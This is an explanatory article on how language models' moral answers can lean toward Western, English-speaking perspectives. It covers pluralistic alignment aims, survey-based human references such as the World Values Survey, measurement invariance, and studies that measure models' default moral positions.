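# Cultural and linguistic skew in the moral perspectives that language models present

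## What it means for a model to present moral perspectives, and how the selection can be skewed

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them moral questions. People disagree about many of these questions, both within and between societies, so every developer determines, by design or by default, which views an answer contains. Researchers use the term *pluralistic alignment* for the attempt to make models represent human disagreement instead of averaging it away. A *pluralistic output* is an answer, or a set of answers, designed to show several moral views on a question.

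### One question, several kinds of answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether an adult child may place an ailing parent in a care home. The model may give a single verdict, such as yes, if the home is good and the child keeps visiting. It may instead list several views: some people hold that children owe their parents care in person, others that paying for good care fulfills their duty, and others that the parent's own wishes decide the question. A researcher may also ask the question in a thousand separate conversations and count how often the model gives each verdict.

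The list form already appears in research. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) includes a test prompt about a family that meets every New Year to divide the care of its ageing members. A daughter, Anika, wants to hire an agency instead, partly because the ritual pushes the same women into unpaid work. Her father thinks the ritual holds the family together. The model's task is to list every morally relevant feature of the story and nothing else.

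*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its standard definitions of a pluralistic model. One of these, *Overton pluralism*, is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Here, the window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if it has inconclusive evidence behind it or if a significant part of the population would accept it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output matches this set, whether it gives the views one by one or combines them in a single response. For the care home question, the list must therefore include every view that some stated population finds reasonable, and no others. An answer's *coverage* is the share of those views that it represents.

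*Steerable pluralism* means that when a prompt names a perspective, the model should give an answer that follows from it. Asked to reply as someone who believes that children owe their parents care in person, a model fails if it writes that home care would be nicer but every family must choose for itself. This answer shifts toward that view but does not express it. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist on distinguishing a shift toward a perspective from a faithful expression of it.

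*Distributional pluralism* needs a count of human answers to set beside the count of model answers. A model has it, relative to a population G, if it gives each answer y about as often as the members of G do:

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

The *human reference* is the group whose recorded views are used for the comparison. A common choice is the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people in many countries the same questions about values, including whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. The IHSN Survey Catalog, an online library of survey data, lists the counts of answers. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, from 2018, 62% of 3,036 respondents agree strongly, another 36% agree, and fewer than 1% disagree. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the Netherlands, from 2022, about 12% of 2,145 respondents agree, 28% neither agree nor disagree, and 54% disagree.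 These percentages come from raw counts, which according to the catalogue should not be read as population estimates, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. The survey item is also not quite the same as the care home question, since a person can agree that children have this duty and think that a good home fulfils it.

A model that affirmed the duty in 98 of 100 samples would match the Chinese respondents well but the Dutch respondents badly. So a lack of variety in the answers is not in itself a fault, and calling a model "pluralistic" means little without specifying which aim and which people are meant. A model can also meet one aim and miss another. A list that gives each Dutch view one line satisfies Overton pluralism but does not show how many people hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions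 at once.

### From corpus to answer

Training starts with a *training corpus*, a huge body of text, much of it crawled from the web. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Over billions of these steps, the model comes to match the frequencies in the corpus. According to Sorensen and colleagues, the model will therefore produce an answer roughly in proportion to how often internet users write it.

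A society that writes little online, or in a language that the web crawl mostly misses, has little influence on the moral perspectives a model learns. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the people whose writing is in the corpus do not know it is there, and that developers build their own values into the filters they use to judge the quality of text.

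A model fresh from the corpus continues text; it does not dependably answer questions. *Post-training* teaches it to. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model then learns to produce answers that earn more of it, under a penalty for straying far from where it began. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the optimum of this procedure:

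π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the probability of answer y before post-training, r is its reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. Because the reward is in the exponent, a slight majority among annotators can lead the model to give one answer almost every time. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers "permissible" and "wrong" equally often before post-training, and that "permissible" earns a reward only 0.1 higher, perhaps because slightly more annotators liked it. After post-training, the model answers "permissible" 73% of the time at β = 10 and more than 99% of the time at β = 50.

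Some measurements fit this account. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models' answers with survey answers from different countries, before and after post-training. They used a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For a small version of Google's Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Since both distances rose, the change looks more like a general narrowing than a move toward American opinion.

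The last stage is *sampling*, in which software draws one token after another from the model's probabilities each time someone uses the model. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so a view with a 40% probability may never appear in a verdict, however often the user asks.

### Skew of position, of range and of framing

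In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues labeled the populations that dominate psychological research *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Writers on language models borrowed the term to describe a similar imbalance. Sorensen and colleagues describe many models as skewed toward male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the skew to predominantly English corpora.

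The label "Western" is useful shorthand, but it covers a range of opinions. Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka (2024), in *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility*, analysed how 34,091 people in 21 European Union countries responded to the statement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), Finland averaged 2.59, Germany 3.10, France 3.88 and Croatia 4.19. Differences between countries accounted for only about a fifth of the variance, and the rest was between people in the same country. "Western" answers to the care home question therefore include most of the possible answers, and a model might lean toward the typical Finnish view and away from the typical French one.

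What exactly leans also needs separating, because a test that finds one kind of skew may be blind to another.

**Skew of position** is skew in a model's *default position*, the moral answer it gives when the prompt names no culture, person or viewpoint. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to three commercial models on behalf of users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than WVS answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. The overall lean towards individualism is plausible, but the estimate of its size is not very reliable, because other language models did the scoring and the survey items only loosely match the dilemmas (advice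 on arranged marriage, for example, is compared with attitudes to divorce). Also, 540 of the 840 prompts named the user's country, so the average mixes the default position with the models' response to a national label.

**Skew of range** concerns which views appear at all. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values in models' moral advice with those in people's own judgments of real dilemmas. The models' advice often drew on the same values as people's judgments but relied disproportionately on a narrower subset of them. It captured the variety of judgments least well where people disagreed strongly, which is where a reader would most want the other views.

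**Skew of framing** is skew in how a disagreement is set up, including its vocabulary, its opposing sides and the kinds of reason that count. Metaphors, idioms and narrative conventions carry values, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes, and a model that learns from culturally specific texts adopts the assumptions in them. Anika's story, for example, ends on a choice between established family structures and the revision of inherited roles, so a model that lists its features faithfully will list tradition on one side and change on the other. A different storyteller might have begun with what the old people need at night, or with what the daughter received from them as a child. The skew in this case comes from the prompt, and whoever runs the test has to avoid attributing it to the model.

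The framing of an answer can assume a particular kind of welfare system. Kääriäinen and colleagues found that the availability and quality of formal care explained 71% of the differences between countries in their study. They interpret this to mean that people feel less duty to provide care themselves where decent services exist. An answer that treats a care home as one acceptable option among several assumes that a decent one is available, so it doesn't address the choice facing a reader whose town has none.

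These skews can occur independently. An answer might give no verdict and list four considerations: the parent's comfort, the child's career, the siblings' fair shares and the cost. Every item assumes that the child is free to weigh the options, and the answer omits the view that care is simply a duty. Adding that view as "some cultures expect children to sacrifice themselves" would widen the range but worsen the framing, because the answer would present reasons for one side but explain the other only as a cultural expectation. Conversely, a model may say "yes, it is permissible" whenever nobody specifies a viewpoint, but still present the case for care at home, on request, in terms its adherents would endorse.

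Dierking and colleagues found experimental evidence for part of this separation. They trained models toward one side of value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. That side came to dominate the models' default answers, and the models also became worse at adopting the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Training them further on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the defaults largely unchanged. The training signal was far more one-sided than any commercial developer's, so the experiments show what can happen but provide little evidence of how much it has happened in a given product. They do show that a model's steerability can't be inferred from its defaults, or its defaults from its steerability.

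### The proposal and the worry

Critics fear that current models will give many people much the same moral advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses the term *value homogenization* for the way models may reinforce dominant norms and marginalize other value systems. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a social loop in which people absorb the models' phrasing and outlook into their own speech and writing, and argues that the narrowing favors the norms of English-speaking, better-off populations in the Global North.

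Pluralistic output looks like the natural remedy, because if models answered contested moral questions with many views, the text they add to the world would not converge on one. Sorensen and colleagues also favour Overton pluralism for the reader's sake, since several conflicting judgments encourage deliberation in a way that one confident piece of advice does not. Developers have moved some way in this direction. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks for nuance amid "moral uncertainty and disagreement" and, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, for respectful engagement with a wide range of perspectives.

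The many views a model presents may all come from one society's debate. Every society has its own *range of disagreement*, the set of moral views that its members hold and treat as open to debate. The Dutch respondents disagree about whether people have a duty to care for an ill parent at all. Hardly any of the Chinese respondents deny this duty, so if Chinese families argue over care homes, they presumably argue about what the duty requires. An answer that gives three views on whether children owe their parents care would seem broad to a reader in Chengdu but would miss what people there disagree about. If such answers fill the web and later models learn from them, they would spread one society's sense of which moral questions are open to debate. This would be harder to notice than the spread of a slogan, because each answer seems balanced on its own.

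A well-intentioned developer can still skew the selection, because someone has to decide what counts as a wide range of perspectives. Pourdavood (2026) notes in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that people write the principles models follow, so the models may reflect those people's cultural perspectives. Research on this question is also limited. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated both a pluralistic aim and an empirical human reference. Four of them dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those four used country or region as a condition or a point of comparison.

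## Choosing the people whose views the model is compared with

A claim that a model is skewed is meaningless until the tester says which group of people its answers are being compared with. For example, a model whose answers on the duty to care for an ill parent are close to those of the Dutch respondents is far from the Chinese ones. A report that the model "leans individualist" therefore makes sense only relative to the Chinese group, or to a mixture of societies that the report should name.

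Researchers who compare a model with the whole world still have to choose how to weight the countries. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the World Values Survey (WVS) with the European Values Study (EVS) and covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. Its 3,036 Chinese respondents make up under 2% of the total, although more than a sixth of the world's people live in China. Weighting by population would correct this, but a few large countries would then dominate the result. For this reason, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) chose not to weight by population in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which compared models with people in 29 European countries and Israel.

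### Surveys of national populations

Many testers start with the World Values Survey (WVS). *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave language models questionnaires, and nine of them use the WVS. Its main attraction is its sampling. According to the WVS, the seventh wave aimed to represent all adults who had lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their citizenship or language. It targeted an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and the United States. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error for a view that half the country holds is about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 60 people within that sample, it is about 13 points, so a tester who wants to compare a model with,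 say, elderly rural women may have very little data.

The household rule has an odd consequence for the care home question, since it leaves out the people who live in care homes.

Language narrows the sample further. National teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. GESIS lists Hindi as the only fieldwork language for India and Urdu as the only one for Pakistan, so a tester who prompts a model in Tamil or Punjabi can't compare the output with answers given in that language. Survey methods also varied, with the Chinese respondents speaking to an interviewer and the Dutch respondents of 2022 filling in a web form. Some people may find it harder to deny a duty to their parents in front of a stranger, which could explain a little of the gap between the two countries, though hardly most of it.

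These data are also getting old. The American fieldwork took place in April and May 2017, before any of today's chat assistants existed. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but national teams must raise their own money. A year later, the World Values Survey (2025) was still looking for researchers to run the survey in many countries of Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Another problem, raised by Wightman and colleagues, is that the WVS questions and published results are probably in the models' training text, so a good match may partly reflect memorization. They used the European Social Survey instead, which lacks the WVS's global coverage.

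A closed survey question also records a position without its reasons. Someone who agrees that children owe their parents care cannot add "unless the parent was violent", and the data leave out any view the questionnaire's designers did not think of.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also surveys national samples in many countries, mostly about politics and international affairs. In 2013 it asked people in 40 countries whether practices such as divorce, abortion and drinking alcohol were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or "not a moral issue". The third option is useful here because it bears directly on a society's range of disagreement, whereas the WVS scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" only makes sense if there is something to justify. Testers often use Pew's data through GlobalOpinionQA, a benchmark that Durmus and colleagues built in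 2023 from Pew and WVS questions. At least four of the 29 eligible works in the survey by Wu and Bodhwani test against it, so agreement among those four is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The best-known summary of these surveys is a chart by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which give religion a large role, to secular-rational values. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

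Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, describe how a country gets its place. The calculation starts from ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is, and two indices, one for putting free speech and participation ahead of order and prices, the other for valuing independence over obedience in children. After putting the answers on a common scale, researchers apply principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the ten indicators that varies most from person to person, then a second one that is uncorrelated with it. A rotation lines the two sums up with the axes, and a rescaling gives each person coordinates:

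x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The country's position is the survey-weighted average of its respondents' coordinates. A tester places a model by asking it the same questions and applying the same weights.

The two axes capture 39% of the variation in individual answers, according to Greco and colleagues. *Measuring the Machine* quotes Inglehart's figure of 71%, but that is for variation among societies. Averaging answers within each country removes most of the disagreement among its people, so the axes capture a larger share of the variation that remains. Missing answers also limit the map. The 2023 edition covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), but Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found complete data on all ten indicators for only 88.

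The map has two larger gaps when used to test moral perspectives. Only two of its ten indicators concern whether an act is justifiable, and none concerns duties to relatives, even though the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the horizontal axis as autonomy from kinship obligations. Because each country is a single point, a society split between two extremes can also appear in the same place as one where nearly everyone is in the middle. The map can help locate a model's default position, but it doesn't measure how much of the range of views the model covers.

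### Moral questionnaires, native judgments and free text

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from a psychological theory on which moral judgments grow out of a few intuitions that each culture develops differently. The current version, the MFQ-2, measures six values:

- **Care** is concern about the suffering of others.
- **Equality** is the wish that people receive the same treatment and the same outcomes.
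- **Proportionality** is the wish that people receive what their effort or contribution has earned.
- **Loyalty** is commitment to one's own group.
- **Authority** is respect for legitimate superiors and for tradition.
- **Purity** is the avoidance of physical or spiritual contamination.

Respondents rate six statements for each value from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score is the average of the six ratings. Greco and colleagues report that the MFQ-2 draws on evidence from 25 populations. It is better suited to describing a person than to recording the positions in a debate. Two people with high care scores may disagree completely about the care home, and filial duty has no scale of its own, so it would presumably show up across care, loyalty and authority. Libovický adds that testers often score a model's answers with the questionnaire's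 key and do no further analysis. Without human scores for comparison, the resulting moral profile can't show that the model is closer to one population than to another.

Natively collected judgments are closer to real moral questions. *UniMoral*, a dataset described in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), contains dilemmas and verdicts gathered separately in each of six languages, without translation. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) instead took 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with a set of Chinese dilemmas, and used language models to translate each set into the other language. Translation gives every group the same story, but the story keeps the concerns of its place of origin, such as the privacy and personal autonomy that often frame the Reddit posts. Native stories reflect each community's own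 concerns, but a difference in verdicts may then come from a difference in the stories.

Neither kind of dataset represents a nation the way a household survey does. *One Model, Many Morals* warns against treating a language as a stand-in for a culture. The people willing to judge dilemmas or model outputs online are also rarely typical. The human evaluators of *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of people's values from many countries, were disproportionately young and male. The researchers asked them what was typical of their country instead of what they preferred, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

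Of these references, only free-text opinions can record a view nobody anticipated. People write what they think in their own words, and researchers group the texts into distinct viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani point out that this matters for Overton pluralism because even a very diverse set of raters cannot reveal a view missing from the list of candidate views they choose from. However, free text requires more judgment by the researchers, who must decide when two texts express the same view and which views count as reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of for whom a view is supposed to be reasonable, and observes that a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different ideas of what counts as a valid justification. A reference for the care home question would differ depending on whether it came from nurses, daughters or residents.

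### The grid of aims and references

In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature by aim and by human reference. Their grid has three columns. An "aggregate population" is a group that the researchers treat as a whole, "country and region" applies only when geography is a condition or a point of comparison, and "subgroup" means a part of the population that shares some social attribute, such as age or religion. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, 29 qualified. Some belong in several cells, which gives 38 assignments:

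| Aim | Aggregate population | Country and region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The cell for Overton pluralism by country and region is empty, but a test of that kind is needed to find out whether models present one society's range of disagreement as everyone's. OvertonBench, whose participants were American, counts as "aggregate" because it makes no comparison by country. The other two empty cells are less informative. Steering a model toward "the population as a whole" is an unusual goal, and Wu and Bodhwani regard the zero for it as sensitive to their coding rules.

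One person did all the coding, and no second coder checked it. One of the four studies coded as Overton is borderline because its authors describe their aim as distributional. A different coder might change a few numbers, but the count of zero for Overton pluralism by country would change only if the search missed a study or the rules excluded one that others would include.

The choice of column matters because a good match to a whole population can hide a complete failure on its parts. Wu and Bodhwani give a numerical example, which fits the care home question well. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of city dwellers and villagers, and that 80% of the city dwellers but only 20% of the villagers prefer a care home to care by the family. A model that simulates both groups gets them the wrong way round, with 20% for the city and 80% for the villages. The share preferring a care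 home is then:

People: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Model: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

The usual measure of error here is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It is zero for the population and 0.6 for each group. The population match is perfect only because the groups are equal in size. If 70% of the people lived in cities, the true total would be 62% and the model's 38%, an error of 0.24, which is still much smaller than the error for either group. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often this happens, but any pooled international sample carries the same risk, with countries in place of the city and the villages.

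Grouping people by country can hide disagreement in the same way. Some researchers find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that nations are strong cultural units. Wightman and colleagues review this long dispute, and in their own data, a respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement with models as 15 social and demographic variables combined. Country and those variables together explained considerably more than either alone, so a tester with enough respondents should report results both by country and by social and demographic group.

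### Whether a question means the same in two societies

All these comparisons assume that people who give different answers have different views, but those people may have understood the question differently. Suppose Chinese respondents take "care for an ill parent" to include paying for a nurse, while Dutch respondents think of washing and feeding the parent themselves. The two groups could then hold the same view of what children owe and still give different answers.

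*Measurement invariance* is the property of an instrument that works the same way in every group. Statisticians usually test it with a model in which a person's answer depends on an underlying value v:

answer = τ + λ × v + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and τ is the answer's starting level. Configural invariance requires that the same questions measure the same value in each society. Metric invariance also requires equal λ, and scalar invariance requires equal τ as well. Researchers need all three to compare national averages. Suppose two societies have the same average value of 3 and the same λ of 1, but τ is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their average answers will be 3 and 4, and a researcher will report a cultural difference that does not exist.

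Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, who concluded that the WVS value scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. There is support for metric invariance in the European Social Survey's 21 short descriptions of people's values, but metric invariance is not enough to justify comparing averages. Two of the map's indicators show how invariance could fail. "Most people" may mean neighbours to one respondent and strangers to another, and the importance of God is an awkward measure of religion where people mainly honour ancestors.

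The same doubt applies to comparing people with a language model. Libovický tested whether models' answers to different questions correlate with one another the way people's do. For example, people who want religion to have a larger public role more often say that mothers of young children should stay at home. In one setup, an older Mistral model's answers were about as close to the average American answers as Western countries' averages are to one another, but the correlations among its answers differed from the American ones far more than Iran's did. A model can therefore match a population's average answers without reproducing the correlations that give the scales their meaning.

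Critics also suspect that surveys designed by Western researchers bias the comparison. The WVS account of its map describes the worldwide shift toward secular and self-expression values as "emancipatory moral progression". This opinion doesn't change any country's position on the map, but it suggests which differences the designers thought most important. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* takes six of its value areas, among them the rule of law and non-discrimination, from European Union policy documents. In defence of the map, Inglehart argued that the dimension of individualism and autonomy is so robust that researchers can hardly avoid finding it. Its repeated appearance shows that the pattern is stable, but only across the kinds of question that researchers keep asking. WVS teams may include up to 40 questions of their own, which lets them cover local concerns, but an international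 comparison can't use a question asked in only one country.

The likely effect of such a tilt depends on what the tester wants to find. A model's measured distance from Nigerian or Pakistani opinion is less reliable than its distance from Dutch opinion, because the evidence that the scales work is weakest outside rich democracies. For skew of range and framing, omission is the more serious problem, since a questionnaire with no question about what a good son owes his parents cannot reveal that a model neglects the subject. A tester can at least check the existing questions by asking a few dozen people in each society to explain their answers before treating those answers as the standard.

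## Locating a model's default moral position

To find a model's default position, researchers ask it survey questions without naming a country, person or viewpoint, then check which societies gave the most similar answers. Most studies since 2023 have found that Western societies are the closest. How close they are is much less certain, and a paper from August 2026 argues that the usual test is too noisy to measure this.

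### Turning a survey into a test

The tester copies each survey question with its answer options and asks the model to choose an answer. Even a small change in wording can affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked models about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, because one model kept refusing to answer the question as the survey worded it. The reworded question was the least reliable of their ten. When they restored the original wording, it became the sixth most reliable.

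Each reply is a random draw, so a single reply is weak evidence. Wightman and colleagues asked every model each question 20 times, and other researchers have collected a thousand replies per question. If the developer gives access to the model's token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of each option directly instead.

The tester then varies the parts of the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as the description of the respondent ("a typical person", "a world citizen") and the order of the options. Libovický reports that Rupprecht and colleagues rephrased WVS questions and answers in 2025 and found that the models' reactions resembled human response biases.

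Testers need to count refusals separately from answers, because coding a refusal as the middle of the scale records a moderate opinion that the model never expressed. In the tests by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about 21% of the time, while Mistral Large did so less than 1% of the time.

### One item, worked through

Take the statement "Adult children have a duty to care for an ill parent", with the options agree, neither and disagree. The numbers here are invented. A model answers 100 times, 50 times with "agree" listed first and 50 times with "disagree" first. It picks the first option 9 times in each half, the last option once, and "neither" 40 times. Either half alone would suggest a slight lean for or against the duty, but the lean comes entirely from the order of the options. Pooling the halves removes it:

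| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Average (disagree = 1, agree = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Country A | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Country B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.2 |

Judged by averages, the model matches Country A perfectly. But Country A is split down the middle, and the model hardly ever takes a side. A distance between distributions picks this up. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* compares the model's distribution P and the country's distribution Q with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2:

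JS distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For Country B, M is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The first sum is 0.054 and the second is 0.042. Half their total is 0.048, and the square root is 0.22. The same calculation for Country A gives 0.63, so by this measure the model is much closer to Country B.

Correlation requires several items and doesn't reflect the overall level of the answers. If a country's average ratings of three acts are 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and the model's are 4, 7 and 10, the correlation is 1, even though the model is two points more permissive about each act. A position on the Inglehart-Welzel map reflects the level but reduces ten answers to two coordinates. Two testers with the same data may therefore name different "closest countries" if each reports only one of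 these measures and they choose different ones.

### Three studies from 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one Anthropic chat model the 2,556 questions in GlobalOpinionQA. They measured the similarity between the model's answers and those of people in each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

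A model's answers can differ greatly even from those of the country they most resemble. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of American respondents, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. On sex between unmarried adults, about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose "morally unacceptable", but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and put 67% on "depends on the situation". Americans resemble Russians more than they resemble the model on this point, so it would be wrong to call the model's answer American.

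Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, sampled 1,000 answers to each World Values Survey question from an OpenAI model that they identify only as GPT. They compared the model's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and the nations farthest from it included Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the correlation between the model's answers and a nation's average answers fell as the nation's cultural distance from the United States rose (r = −0.70). Even the closest nations may not have been very similar to the model, because it was an outlier from every human population on two of the 20 main dimensions of variation.

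In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They asked each model the map's ten questions in English and, for every model except GPT-3, averaged the results over ten descriptions of the respondent. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values, but they differed on the other axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional.

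They prompted the model with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." A model could follow this instruction by describing its picture of an average human, which may differ from its default position. That picture is also skewed. When Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might identify themselves, it mostly listed personal characteristics, as WEIRD respondents do, and seldom the family ties and social roles that people in many other societies name.

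Later work has cast doubt on the distances reported in these studies. Libovický tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 WVS questions and changed only how he obtained the answers. He had the models either give just a number or write out their reasons first, and he compared random sampling with *greedy decoding*, the equivalent of a temperature of zero. The older Mistral model, Mistral 7B, came close to American averages when it gave reasons and he sampled its answers, with a mean squared difference of 0.022. With greedy decoding the difference was 0.188. The difference between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and between Germans and Iranians 0.069. The same model can therefore appear close to a Western society or unlike any society in the survey, depending on how its answers are obtained. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers, letting the model reason first, and reporting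 several measures.

### Newer models, and groups smaller than a country

Another change of method complicates comparisons between generations of models. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) filled in sentences such as "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}" with opposite pairs of words, for example "right" and "wrong". They used the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities as the model's moral score. For many older or smaller models, the correlation between these scores and survey answers was near zero or negative, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it was −0.33 on the WVS. Newer models such as GPT-4o did far better, but OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities, so the researchers asked GPT-4o for a rating directly. Its scores were therefore not strictly comparable with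 those based on log-probabilities.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) addressed this by applying both methods to 20 models, most of them from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3. For every model, direct ratings correlated more strongly with the surveys, by an average of 0.10 on the WVS and 0.17 on Pew. Part of the apparent progress in the earlier comparison may therefore have come from the method. The May 2026 version reports an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Claude 3 Opus had the highest overall correlation on the WVS, at 0.90.

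These figures measure how much more accurately models recall some countries' norms than others'. They are often read as evidence of default positions, but every prompt named a country and told the model to recall that country's norms. A model may accurately report what Nigerians think of divorce and still express a very different view when the prompt doesn't mention Nigeria. The correlations are also inflated because they pool topics as well as countries. A model that had learned only that people nearly everywhere condemn wife-beating more than divorce would still score above zero. *EvalMORAAL* also codes Pew's answer "not a moral issue" as 0, halfway between acceptable and unacceptable and the same as no answer, so its scores don't show when people consider a topic outside morality.

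Wightman and colleagues come closer to measuring the default, since their English prompts named no country or persona. They also tested the newest models of any study here: GPT-5.2 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two reasoning settings. They took 47 questions from the European Social Survey and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 individuals. For a question with R answer options, the agreement between a person p and a model m is:

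A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

The average over all questions is the person's alignment score. Across the ten models, Swedes had the highest scores and Bulgarians the lowest. The gap was 0.09, so on a ten-point scale, Bulgarian answers were on average about 0.9 points farther from the models' answers than Swedish answers. The pattern of group differences was similar across the models, including the Chinese ones. The familiar lean toward rich Western societies therefore also appears within Europe, with different questions and much newer models.

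A model can score high on alignment by choosing middle answers, even if it doesn't share people's values. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall alignment, 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never more than about half the scale away from anyone's opinion.

Whether a country is the right unit for such comparisons depends on the questions. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than the gap within any social category. Muslims and Protestants differed by about 0.05, and people who found it hardest to live on their income differed from the most comfortable by about 0.04. National differences in education, income or religion did not explain the gaps between countries either. When the researchers reweighted each national sample to give all countries the same social make-up, the spread of country averages barely shrank (from 0.032 to 0.029 for Claude Opus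 4.6).

Country explained much less of the variation between individuals on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a respondent resembles someone who cares about tradition or success, than it did on the full set, at least for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Even country and 15 social characteristics together left at least 57% of the variation unexplained. Country is thus a reasonable unit for attitudes to public questions but a weaker one for personal values. Poorer, less educated and more religious respondents also tended to give answers farther from the models' answers. This may be partly because the survey includes several questions on religion, gender and homosexuality.

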